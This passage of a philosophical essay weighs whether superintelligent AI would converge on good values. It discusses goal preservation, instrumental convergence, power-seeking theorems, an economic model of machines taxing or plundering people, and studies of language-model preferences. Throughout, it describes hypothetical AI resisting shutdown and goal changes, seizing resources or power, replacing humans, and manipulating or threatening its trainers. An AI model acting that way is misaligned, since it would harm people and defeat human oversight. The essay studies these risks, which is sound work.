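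Heylighen also argues against the possibility of any mind with a single fixed goal. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can be played in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No machine can evaluate so many options against its goal, so an intelligent system needs values that let it recognize immediately what is relevant. Researchers call this difficulty the *frame problem*. Heylighen concludes that a machine with only one goal would face too many possibilities and could not even list the potential obstacles to its plan, which might include termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

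Chess programs are a counterexample to the general argument. They cannot examine 10⁸⁸ games either, yet they beat every human by quickly estimating which positions are likely to lead to a win. A sand-counter could likewise learn what is relevant to counting sand and ignore the rest. It would not need a complete list of obstacles, just as a builder does not need one to put up a house. The frame problem shows that intelligence requires a good sense of relevance, which can serve a single goal as well as many.

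His point about language models is more persuasive because it concerns how people actually make them. It implies that one important kind of AI is likely to start with values learned from people. Experiments are needed to find out whether those values still control the models' behavior as the models become more capable, and a later section discusses them. His point does not refute Bostrom's thesis about possible minds, because a claim about one kind of machine does not show that other kinds are impossible.

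### Swinburne's omniscient and perfectly free being

In *The Coherence of Theism* (1977), the philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne argued that God's perfect goodness follows from his omniscience and perfect freedom. This argument seems to supply what the convergence argument lacks.

1. Moral judgements are true or false, so an omniscient being knows which acts are good and which are bad.
2. To recognise that an act is good is to see a reason for doing it.
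3. People do what they believe to be wrong only because something other than reason influences them, such as a craving or a habit. A perfectly free being is subject to no such influence.
4. So a being that is omniscient and perfectly free never does what is bad overall.

The assumption of perfect freedom replaces the premise that moral motivation outweighs all others. A perfectly free being has no motivations that compete with its moral motivation, so that motivation does not need to be strong.

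To make the sand-counter perfectly free in Swinburne's sense, we would have to remove its desire to count sand, because that is the kind of influence he excludes. But an ordinary planning program without a goal cannot rank one plan above another, so it does nothing or acts at random. Recognizing good reasons is enough to make Swinburne's God act. Engineers who wanted a machine like that would have to make moral reasons determine how it ranks its plans, which would mean giving it a moral final goal themselves.

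The argument may well be sound for a being that has both attributes. But an intelligence explosion would at most increase a machine's knowledge and power, and nothing in Good's loop produces freedom in Swinburne's sense. A machine that never got tired or angry would be free of the influences that most often lead people astray, but it might still want only to count sand.

Barta (2023), in *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from theology. He replaces the divine attributes with physical ones, so a "godlike" machine is as capable, knowledgeable and well aligned with good values as physical law allows. He argues that probably no machine can be all three. Engineers can rarely maximise two properties of a design at once, and a single piece of knowledge that makes a machine worse would create a conflict. For example, the last discovery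 in physics might need an experiment violent enough to destroy the experimenter. A machine might also discover that there are no moral truths and give up its moral impulses, or become so powerful that it regards morality as a code for weaker beings.

A conflict between maximum knowledge and maximum goodness need not matter much. A machine that skipped the fatal experiment would lack one fact but could otherwise be both learned and good. Barta does not show how large the sacrifice would be, and it might be tiny.

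But his example of a machine that loses its morals through knowledge raises a problem for optimists. It assumes, as they do, that a mind's beliefs about morality can change its final goals. If so, the effect of knowledge depends on whether there are moral truths. A sand-counter that discovered moral truths might become kind, but a kind machine that discovered there were none might stop caring. If beliefs about morality cannot change final goals, neither discovery would change what the machines ultimately pursue.

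### Convergence through evolution

Sekatskaya also describes how intelligent beings could come to share values even if there are no moral truths. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies separately because both had to move through water. In the same way, any intelligent beings that have to cooperate might arrive at similar norms. A rule against killing members of one's own group is likely in any social species, since groups without it tend to die out. AI systems could acquire such norms from human writing and training, or discover them because cooperation benefits them.

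She acknowledges that the norms would last only while cooperation remained useful to everyone involved. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that makes people stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. A superintelligence able to rewrite itself might do the equivalent, deleting its concern for humans once it no longer needed them.

She answers that people who love babies would refuse the pill even for money. An AI might refuse too, if it identified with its values and had not merely obeyed them under threat. She thinks this requires AI systems to have stable characters and a legal right not to have their minds altered without their consent.

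The answer is plausible, but the reason it gives for a kind machine to stay kind is also a reason for a machine with a pointless goal, such as the sand-counter, to keep that goal. Suppose someone offers the sand-counter a pill that would make it love babies and lose interest in sand. Taking the pill would be a disaster by the standard of its current goal.

### Keeping a goal through self-improvement

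Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made this point about self-improving systems in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, using the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist changed the agent's goals so that it enjoyed burning books, it would later destroy the books it now wants to protect. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom calls preserving one's final goals *goal-content integrity* and counts it among the instrumental goals that agents with very different final goals would share.

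The machine would use its current goal to decide whether to change that goal. Suppose the sand-counter expects to complete 1,000 counts of Boracay if it keeps its goal, and only one if it adopts a moral goal. After the change it would be content with one count, but it has to decide before the change, when it still prefers 1,000. It would favor improvements in its speed or knowledge for the same reason, because they lead to more counts. So the machine has reason to improve nearly everything about itself except its final goal.

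Bostrom describes four situations in which an agent might change its final goals deliberately.

- *Signalling*: others will make a deal only with an agent that they can see is committed to keeping its promises, so it adopts promise-keeping as a final goal.
- *Other people's preferences*: others care what the agent wants, and it changes its goals to please or frustrate them.
- *Preferences about its own goals*: the agent already wants to become, say, more compassionate.
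- *Storage*: part of the goal is expensive to store and almost never makes a difference, so the agent deletes it.

The sand-counter can show how such a change would come about. Suppose it would make 1,000 counts if left alone, but people will try to switch it off, with a 90% chance of success, unless it accepts concern for humans as a second final goal. The new goal would take half of its time. Refusing gives an expected 100 counts and accepting gives 500, so it accepts. It becomes partly kind because it is vulnerable, not through moral insight. If it had first grown strong enough to cut the chance of being switched off to 10%, refusing would give an expected 900 counts, and it would refuse.

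An agent that wants to keep its goal may still lose it. Yampolskiy points out that a proof of safety applies only to one version of a program, so a self-improving machine would need a new proof for every rewrite. He also cites Löb's theorem, which implies that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A machine that relies only on proofs might therefore be unable to verify a successor that uses the same reasoning. Small errors that do no immediate harm could also accumulate over many rewrites. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of corrupting the goal, about 37% of machines would still have their original goal after 100 rewrites.

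He has argued that advanced machines would also tamper with their own rewards, which researchers call *wireheading*. A sand-counter whose goal was to see a high number on a counter might set the number itself instead of counting sand. Accidents and tampering show that goals may change under self-improvement, but they give no reason to expect the changes to make a machine more moral. A random error in a kind machine would probably make it less kind.

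Another objection is that people often let their values drift and do not seem to mind. Bostrom suggests this may be because they do not know precisely what their final goals are. AI systems that learn their goals from examples might not know theirs precisely either, and would then have less reason to protect them. The argument for goal preservation is therefore strongest for a machine like the sand-counter, which has a definite goal it can state, and weaker for one with many vague and conflicting aims.

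A believer in the convergence argument can object that this calculation assumes the sand-counter will still judge the change by its old goal. If moral knowledge motivates anyone who has it, the knowledge will already have altered what the machine wants. This is a fair reply, but a machine clever enough to foresee the effect would have a reason not to study ethics, just as a person who wants to go on eating meat may avoid films about slaughterhouses. It is therefore doubtful that a mind without limits would learn the moral truths, since it might avoid them even though it could learn them.

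### Identical programs with different goals

Yampolskiy conjectures that self-improving systems would all end up as one small program resembling AIXI. He speculates that these systems would recognise that they are the same agent. Each could then predict the others by simulating them, so they could cooperate across the universe without exchanging messages. He also suggests that humanity might learn its own purpose by studying the program, and find in it what Yudkowsky calls our *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

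The conjecture is about the structure of the program, and programs with the same structure can have different goals. Two identical copies of a chess program can play each other, one trying to win with White and the other with Black. Similarly, one copy of AIXI could receive reward for counting sand and another for scattering it. They would still be rivals, even though each could predict the other perfectly.

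If the goal is part of the program, machines with different goals have different programs, and those programs converge only if one goal replaces the rest. Yampolskiy gives no reason to expect this. He describes a recursively self-improving system as one that tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the *same* goals. He also leaves open whether some parts of the code, such as the encoded goals, would have to stay unchanged from one generation to the next, as some stretches of DNA have in related species.

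His systems converge by making their code as short as possible, and this pressure might even favour simple goals. A full description of what people value would be very long, while "count the grains of sand" is short. By Bostrom's argument about storage, an agent might save space by dropping the parts of its values that it seldom needs. It would have no such reason to drop values that often affect its decisions, so the pressure would probably be slight, and it would not lead towards human morality.

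### Whether moral machines would be good for humans

Even if every premise of the convergence argument is true and the sand-counter becomes perfectly moral, whether this would be good for humans depends on what the moral truths are, and philosophers disagree about that. If we should create as much happiness as possible, then a machine that could use our food and energy to support far happier minds would have a moral reason to replace us. If every person has a right to life that no amount of happiness can outweigh, we would be safe from being replaced, but the machine might still stop things that many people value and that turn out to be wrong.

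Sekatskaya accepts a version of this conclusion. She thinks an AI that discovered a conflict between its makers' instructions and the moral truth would have a duty to disobey the instructions. She expects it would also reject any values that treated it as a mere tool. People could not easily distinguish such a machine from one that had made a mistake in its moral reasoning, because both would refuse instructions and claim to know better. She proposes that nobody may alter an AI without its consent, a right that would protect both machines equally.

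Humans would have less protection if machines' goals converged through evolution than if they converged on moral truth, because norms of cooperation protect those whose cooperation matters. Machines that depended on one another might develop strict rules against harming other machines but not extend them to humans. Similarly, nearly all human societies forbid killing a fellow member, yet humans slaughter tens of billions of chickens a year.

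## A machine with near-absolute power and its reasons to do harm

Humans slaughter chickens for meat, not out of malice, and chickens can neither stop them nor offer them anything better. A machine whose power kept growing might eventually have the same relation to humans, even if its final goals never changed.

As the machine gained power, it would have less to fear from people and so less reason to attack them in self-defence. But it would also need their help less, which would weaken its reasons to treat them well, and it could take over the land, metal and energy that they now use.

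### Shared means to different ends

A machine that counts sand and a machine that makes paperclips have different final goals, but both need energy, do better with faster computers, and fail if someone switches them off. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals like these. Omohundro called them "basic drives" in 2008 and expected advanced AI systems to have them unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we would not say they have a drive to do it.

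Besides preserving final goals, Bostrom's list includes survival, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Not every agent has a use for all of these. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An AI with no difficult decisions left to make might likewise have little use for more intelligence.

A machine's need for resources is its most direct source of conflict with people. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube. But if there is too little energy to finish both projects, the two are probably rivals. People and the sand-counting machine could become rivals in the same way, although nobody objects to counting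 sand. Bostrom adds that people might threaten the machine's plans, and that their bodies are a physical resource.

### Goals that more resources always serve

A machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would always benefit from another computer. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips seems much safer, because it should have no use for more metal once it has made them.

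Bostrom points out that even this machine could go on acquiring resources, perhaps to check again and again that it really had made 32 paperclips. Suppose it is 99.9% sure, and another inspection would make it 99.99% sure. If it loses nothing by inspecting, it carries on, since a tiny gain is better than none. If it loses 0.001 of the value of success with each inspection, it stops, because the expected gain is only 0.0009 of that value. A goal that can be satisfied therefore protects people only if the machine also has some reason to stop.

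A short time limit can remove a machine's reason to gather resources. In Grace's example, a player who mainly wants to win a timed chess game has no reason to stop and raise money for lessons. She also doubts that a useful machine has to take every opportunity to advance its goal. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees without building a mining business to pay for a better house, and a far more capable system might tidy a house or manage someone's social media just as narrowly. Arguments for convergence apply best to an *expected-utility maximiser*. Such an agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its *utility*, and always chooses the action with the highest average utility.

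Literally infinite resources would remove most of the conflict. If a machine had infinitely many tonnes of iron and people used a billion tonnes, taking theirs would leave it with exactly as much as before. It might still want something that exists only once, such as the sand of Boracay, or want to get rid of people who could interfere. The iron example also works only if the machine can use all its iron at once. If it could reach only a finite amount each year, the iron closest to it would still be worth taking.

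As far as anyone knows, physics allows only a finite supply of resources, so whatever people use is unavailable to the machine. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that captured all the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving people their share. But the machine that calculates pi could use that share to compute more digits, and it has no reason to leave people the light unless taking it would have some drawback for the machine.

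Bostrom expects acquiring resources to become much easier as technology matures. One self-copying spaceship might be enough to start settling much of the observable universe. Even a machine whose goals concerned only its home planet could then benefit from collecting distant matter, using it to build defences, and running computers that plan how to use the planet better. As the machine's power grew, people's share would become a smaller part of everything it could have, but also easier to take.

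### Tarsney's random agents

These examples suggest that power is useful for many goals, but they do not prove it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to state the claim precisely enough to prove it. He considers an agent that moves through a series of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. At each point, the agent can choose from a set of *lotteries*, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent has more power at points where it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

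Tarsney wants to predict agents whose goals are unknown, so he assigns his agent's utilities at random. He assumes only that the assignment favours no outcome in advance, that it rules out no range of utilities, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. If two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random. Power is a *weakly* convergent goal if this agent is at least as likely to choose more power as less. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose more power, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1.

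The result depends on what "a wider range" means.

| Compared with the weaker position, the stronger one offers | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| All the same lotteries and some others | More than half |
| All the same lotteries and others in every direction around them | 1 |
| All the same lotteries and some others, after relabelling the outcomes | At least half, and sometimes exactly half |
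| All the same lotteries and others in every direction, after relabelling | More than half |

For the first row, suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C. The weaker position lets the agent choose A or B, and the stronger one also offers C. If no two outcomes have the same utility, C is the agent's favourite a third of the time, and then it takes the stronger position. The rest of the time, the two positions are equally good, so it picks at random. It therefore chooses more power two-thirds of the time.

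For the second row, suppose the weaker position lets the agent raise any one outcome's probability to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. The stronger position lets it reach 80%, leaving 10% for each. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another does better in the stronger position. Money, energy and computing power may confer this kind of power because they help with so many goals, though Tarsney admits that this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

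Relabelling allows comparisons between positions that control different things, but it weakens the prediction. Tarsney describes a choice between a fixed lottery, which gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6, and a position with two lotteries. One of these gives A 1/3 and B 1/2, the other gives A 1/6 and B 2/3, and both give C 1/6. The second position has more options, and it includes the fixed lottery once the labels A and B are swapped. Yet an agent that prefers A takes the fixed lottery and an agent that prefers B takes the other position, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either.

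Survival is a simple case of the first row. A surviving agent could usually get the same result as a destroyed one by choosing to do nothing, so survival only adds options. Free information works similarly because the agent can always ignore it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and in one position an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another position, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving about 8.3% for each of the rest. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless expects a utility of 1 from the first position and 0.92 from the second. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless expects 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second.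 Which position is more attractive therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

### Close to absolute power

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for an expected-utility maximiser than absolute power, so the difficulty of ranking positions disappears. Tarsney also shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small difference to their value.

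How much an agent would risk for such power depends on its other prospects. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 0.99 to a machine, and a failed attempt to seize it is worth 0. If the machine's present prospects are worth 0.4, it should make the attempt even if the chance of failure is almost 60%. If they are worth 0.95, it should accept a chance of failure of only about 4%. Tarsney concludes that we may learn a good deal from convergence about machines with a real chance of near-absolute power, but rather little about machines in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up other desirable options.

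On the same numbers, a machine would probably lose interest in seeking power once it had enough. At 0.99, more power can add at most 0.01, so the machine has little reason to take risks to subdue the people who remain. What it does to them then depends on its final goal, and if the outcome it likes best does not include people, it can now bring that outcome about.

An agent can also gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the order. He thinks one agent's gain in power leaves others with less, at least to some extent, when agents want different things and refuse to give way, but he leaves the exact conditions open.

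### Useful power and catastrophic power

A machine might find power useful and still not harm anyone to get it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that arguments about dangerous AI often combine.

- *Goal Realization*: certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
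- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its power permanently and catastrophically.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that showing AI is dangerous in this way requires showing that the machine would care so little about the consequences that it would accept humanity's disempowerment in order to gain power.

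Most of the theorems that Thorstad criticises build on a 2021 paper by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, who examine how reshuffling an agent's values changes what it prefers. In a simplified version, a machine can either shut down or enter one of three other permanent states. Four different values can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and only 6 of them give shutdown the highest value, so the machine prefers to stay on under most assignments.

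Thorstad first objects that this result concerns avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also gather resources in ways that harm others, but their theorems do not prove that the agents would gather enough to disempower humanity.

He also describes a way to reverse the result. Designers replace the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the rest of the world has three, 97% of the reshufflings put the most valuable state in Dreamland. If this way of counting is reliable, designers have an easy way to make machines harmless. But a sophisticated machine might recognize the trick and value all 97 states much as it values shutdown. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, in Dreamland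 or anywhere else.

The last objection is that reshuffling an agent's values reveals little about the values it has or could easily have had. For example, Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and most ways of reshuffling his values over these acts would make him a criminal. But the number of crimes he could commit hardly affects how likely he was to become a criminal.

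This objection weakens any prediction about real machines that treats their goals as random. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of future AI systems will be anything like random. His result about absolute power doesn't depend on random goals either, because it holds for every expected-utility maximiser that prefers some outcomes to others. Thorstad's distinction between useful and catastrophic power limits that result. A machine devoted to human welfare would also prefer near-absolute power if it could gain it without hurting anyone, and would use that power to help people. A machine that cares nothing for people has no motive to help them, and how it treats them depends on whether they are worth more to it alive and productive.

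### Taxing people or robbing them

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) considers a machine that gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. As long as a government can punish theft and finds it worthwhile to do so, the machine buys the zinc. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time to see whether the machine would take everything.

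Suppose first that no government can punish the machine, but people can flee to the territory of a rival machine that takes less. If the local machine takes too much, people leave and it loses their future output, so it may do better to take only a little at a time. Now suppose that people cannot flee. The machine is then like a dictator with no rivals, who grows richer as the country does. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in what the subjects produce. The machine can do better by taxing people at a rate that leaves them a reason to keep working than by taking everything.

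Four quantities determine which policy pays better.

- *S* is what the machine gets in the first year if it takes everything.
- *s* is what it gets in each later year, when people have less reason to produce.
- *T* is what it gets each year if it only taxes them.
- δ is its patience, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit received next year.

Thompson assumes that *S* is larger than *T* and that *T* is larger than *s*. Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T + ..., which equals T/(1 − δ). Plunder is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good as plunder if

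δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the present value of the output that plunder destroys, and the right side is the extra amount that plunder brings in immediately.

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10. The machine then taxes people if δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. With δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and plundering 190. With δ = 0.7, taxing is worth 100 and plundering about 123, so an impatient machine takes everything.

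Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AI to care only about the short term could backfire. Grace sees short-term goals as a reason to expect less danger, since an agent with such goals has little reason to build up power over many years. Both can be right, because short-term goals may make a weak machine less likely to become powerful but make an already powerful one more likely to plunder.

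Thompson also considers a machine that will meet people only once and so has no interest in their future. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, because the machine cannot steal goods that do not exist yet. If it wants more, it has to pay in advance. It will pay if the goods, discounted for the wait, are worth at least as much to it as ignoring people and looking elsewhere. For example, if trade is worth 50 to the machine and ignoring people is worth 40, it will pay as long as it values later delivery at least 80% as much as immediate delivery.

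Thompson's argument does not imply that the machine would be kind. He accepts that the argument also covers slavery, in which the machine would provide food, healthcare and education as far as these increased what it could extract from people. But he concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the machine nor leave, and that the machine is impatient.

### When people use more than they produce

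Thompson's conclusion depends on the assumption that *T* is larger than *s*, so that plunder leaves the machine with less each year than taxation would. This is plausible if the machine depends on what people make. But removing people would also give it the land, metal and electricity they had been using. If it could use these to produce goods worth 50 a year, *s* would be 50 instead of 10. With δ = 0.9, plunder would then be worth 550, while taxation would still be worth 300.

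No amount of patience can reverse this result if *s* is at least as large as *T*, because plunder then brings in more in the first year and at least as much in every later year. In this example, more patience is even worse for people, since the advantage of plunder rises from about 117 when δ is 0.7 to 250 when it is 0.9 and 2,050 when it is 0.99.

Thompson expects human output to stay valuable because of *comparative advantage*. Even if the machine can mine zinc better than people can, its processors might be more useful for designing spacecraft, so it gains by leaving the mining to people. This would be a good reason to use human workers if they needed no resources, but they need food, space and energy, which the machine could use for something else. After engines arrived, horses could still pull carts, but on many farms their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed and pasture.

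Withholding output has the same weakness. It protects people who produce very little only if they own nothing worth stealing. If their land is valuable to the machine, the machine can take it.

As a machine becomes more powerful, it may therefore have reason first to rule people carefully and later to replace them. Bostrom describes how suddenly this could happen. A machine that calculates pi might cooperate with people until it expected to get more digits by destroying them. Grace says particularly evil people mostly behave acceptably in human society because it is in their interest, but she thinks incentives would probably control a smaller range of bad values in more capable agents.

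The machine might still have a reason to keep people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. If people used only the sunlight that reaches Earth, keeping them would take about a two-billionth of the machine's solar energy. Being worth that much to the machine seems a low standard, but nobody knows whether people would meet it, because the machine might learn everything useful about them early on or find a substitute that uses less energy.

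### Machines that seize their own reward

A powerful machine might also lose interest in the outside world. If its final goal is to receive reward, it could take control of the reward signal and set it to the maximum. In 2011, the AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied agents that could alter their own inputs with an imaginary device called a "delusion box". A machine that used such a device and did nothing else would seem to need little from anyone.

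Hutter doubts that AIXI would hack its reward the way a person takes drugs, because if doing so killed it, its long-term total reward would be small. That is a reason to avoid reckless methods, but a machine that found a safe one could receive the maximum reward for as long as it ran. It would then have a strong reason to prevent anything from interrupting the reward signal.

Suppose the machine gets one unit of reward each year, and there is a 1% annual chance that something will stop it permanently. It can expect about 100 units in total. If it cuts the risk to 0.1% a year, it can expect about 1,000. So even a machine whose only goal is a high number in its own memory could benefit from power stations, spare copies and defences, and it might see anyone able to switch it off as a danger. Hutter thinks AIXI would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers if this brought more reward.

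An impatient machine would care much less about the danger. If it values each year's reward at 90% of the previous year's, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% raises the total value only from about 9.2 to 9.9. Patience can therefore restrain a machine that lives off human output, but it gives a machine that only wants to keep its reward more reason to remove every threat.

Near-absolute power would reduce this motive, since people could no longer interrupt the signal. Other dangers, such as asteroids or failing hardware, would remain. Modest defences might be enough, or the machine might keep strengthening them forever, like the machine that never stopped checking its 32 paperclips.

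### Inward and outward explosions

Hutter describes two ways a society of machines could grow. In an *inward explosion*, it turns a fixed amount of matter into increasingly efficient computers. This ends when the matter has become *computronium*, the best possible computer for its mass. In an *outward explosion*, it turns more and more matter into computers whose efficiency stays the same. This ends only when it has used all the matter it can reach.

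People could watch an inward explosion from a safe distance, as they might watch a black hole. In an outward explosion, they would lose the competition for resources, and Hutter thinks they would probably have to flee. In theory, only the speed of light limits the expansion, so they might eventually be unable to escape.

Machines could gain a lot of computing power without expanding. Lloyd's limit on the speed of a one-kilogram computer is about 5 × 10³² times the speed of today's largest supercomputers. Hutter observes that growth usually follows the path of least resistance. People have begun to explore virtual worlds more than new places, partly because they can design them as they like and partly because expeditions to the deep sea and space are expensive.

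Companies today increase computing power by building more computers as well as faster ones. Better computers also make each additional kilogram of matter more useful. Once a machine has turned all its matter into computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, it can increase its computing power only by getting more matter. If its goal always rewards more computing power, improving the matter it already has may therefore delay the conflict with people without preventing it.

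Competition makes it harder for growth to stay inward. Suppose 999 machines keep one unit of hardware each, while another starts with one unit and doubles its hardware every year. After ten years it has 1,024 units, more than all the others combined. Hutter therefore expects resource-seekers to spread and soon use up whatever is available. A large supply would then become scarce again, even if most of the original machines had modest goals.

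Hutter expects such agents to limit their hostility only when it serves their interests. He thinks economic competition has replaced most wars because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. The threat of loss would protect machines from equally powerful machines, but it would not protect people who were too weak to inflict serious losses. Hutter thinks a world with one powerful government or a single mind could be more peaceful. Such a world would also remove the selection for resource-seekers, but people would have nowhere to flee.

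Thompson regards rival machines as a protection, because people can move to the one that takes the least. But if Hutter's argument is right, a machine that took less might lose to rivals that took more. It could survive if it attracted so many productive people that it grew faster than its rivals, but those people would have to produce more for it than they used.

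## Language models and the relation of capability to harm

Nobody has observed a machine with near-absolute power, but researchers have tested language models of widely differing ability. Their results bear on Heylighen's claim that such models absorb human values along with human knowledge. If greater capability always made models kinder, or always more dangerous, these tests should show it.

### Preferences over 500 outcomes

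Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models have consistent preferences about the world. They used 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two events they preferred and told them to reply only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders because the order can affect the reply.

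From the replies they estimated a utility for every event. The method allows for some inconsistency by treating each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better such a formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

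Coherence rose with capability, which the researchers measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. They tested for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. More capable models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results, as an expected-utility maximiser would. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

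The preferences of more capable models also resembled one another more closely. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this convergence comes from overlapping training data, and some of the preferences they found are implausible as moral truths. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. GPT-4o could no doubt have explained why people think all lives matter equally, but its choices still ranked some lives above others.

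The results on power and control are mixed. The researchers scored each event by how much power it would give an AI, and separated coercive power, which relies on force, from other kinds. More capable models generally disliked coercive power more, though a few highly capable ones did not. Models moderately liked other kinds of power, and this did not change with capability. The researchers also described futures in which a model's preference between two events had reversed. The larger the model, the more it disliked reversals of its strongest preferences. An agent protecting its final goals would have the same dislike, but the study found no sign that current models actively resist such changes.

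All of this evidence consists of replies to questions, and the model gives up nothing by answering. A model may reject coercion in a questionnaire and still use it when avoiding coercion would get in the way of finishing a task. Even in the museum-fire test, where the model only had to name its choice, the largest models often made choices that didn't match their estimated utilities.

The replies might also describe a character that the model has learned to imitate. Mazeika and colleagues reject the idea that models merely repeat their training data, partly because they could read the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. But this finding is also consistent with imitation, because a model that imitates a character well must represent what that character wants. Another of their results makes imitation more plausible. When they offered models a choice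 between $1,000 immediately and a different sum up to five years later, the larger models' choices more closely followed a *hyperbolic* curve, in which the value of a delayed reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly. People discount money in the same way, and a language model has no use for money, so it probably learned the pattern from human writing.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

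A coherent set of preferences is dangerous only if a system can act on it steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail steadily or erratically. An archer whose arrows all land to the left of the target makes a consistent error, while one whose arrows land all around it makes inconsistent ones. Statisticians call these components bias and variance, and for squared errors

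error = bias² + variance.

The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors follow no pattern. In one task, models repaired software and automated tests checked the code. The table shows how the measure works for a single test, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Attempts that pass | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
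|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family. The models attempted most questions at least 30 times. The tasks included software repair, two exams and a set of questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors were substantially less consistent in the longer attempts.

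The effect of model size depended on the task. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy exam questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did, meaning that the networks learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

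Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would make Bostrom's sand-counting machine a poor model of how real systems fail. But an accident can be very harmful, and error-incoherence doesn't measure harm. In the table, it equals the pass rate, so a model whose pass rate rises from 50% to 90% scores as more incoherent while making a fifth as many errors. The researchers acknowledge that a model can have fewer errors and higher error-incoherence. This arithmetic does not explain the results for longer and shorter attempts, which had similar accuracy.

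A more serious limitation is that the tasks had known right answers, and the researchers believe developers had rewarded roughly the right thing in training. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve, because other errors would shrink. Theories of dangerous AI are mostly about such cases.

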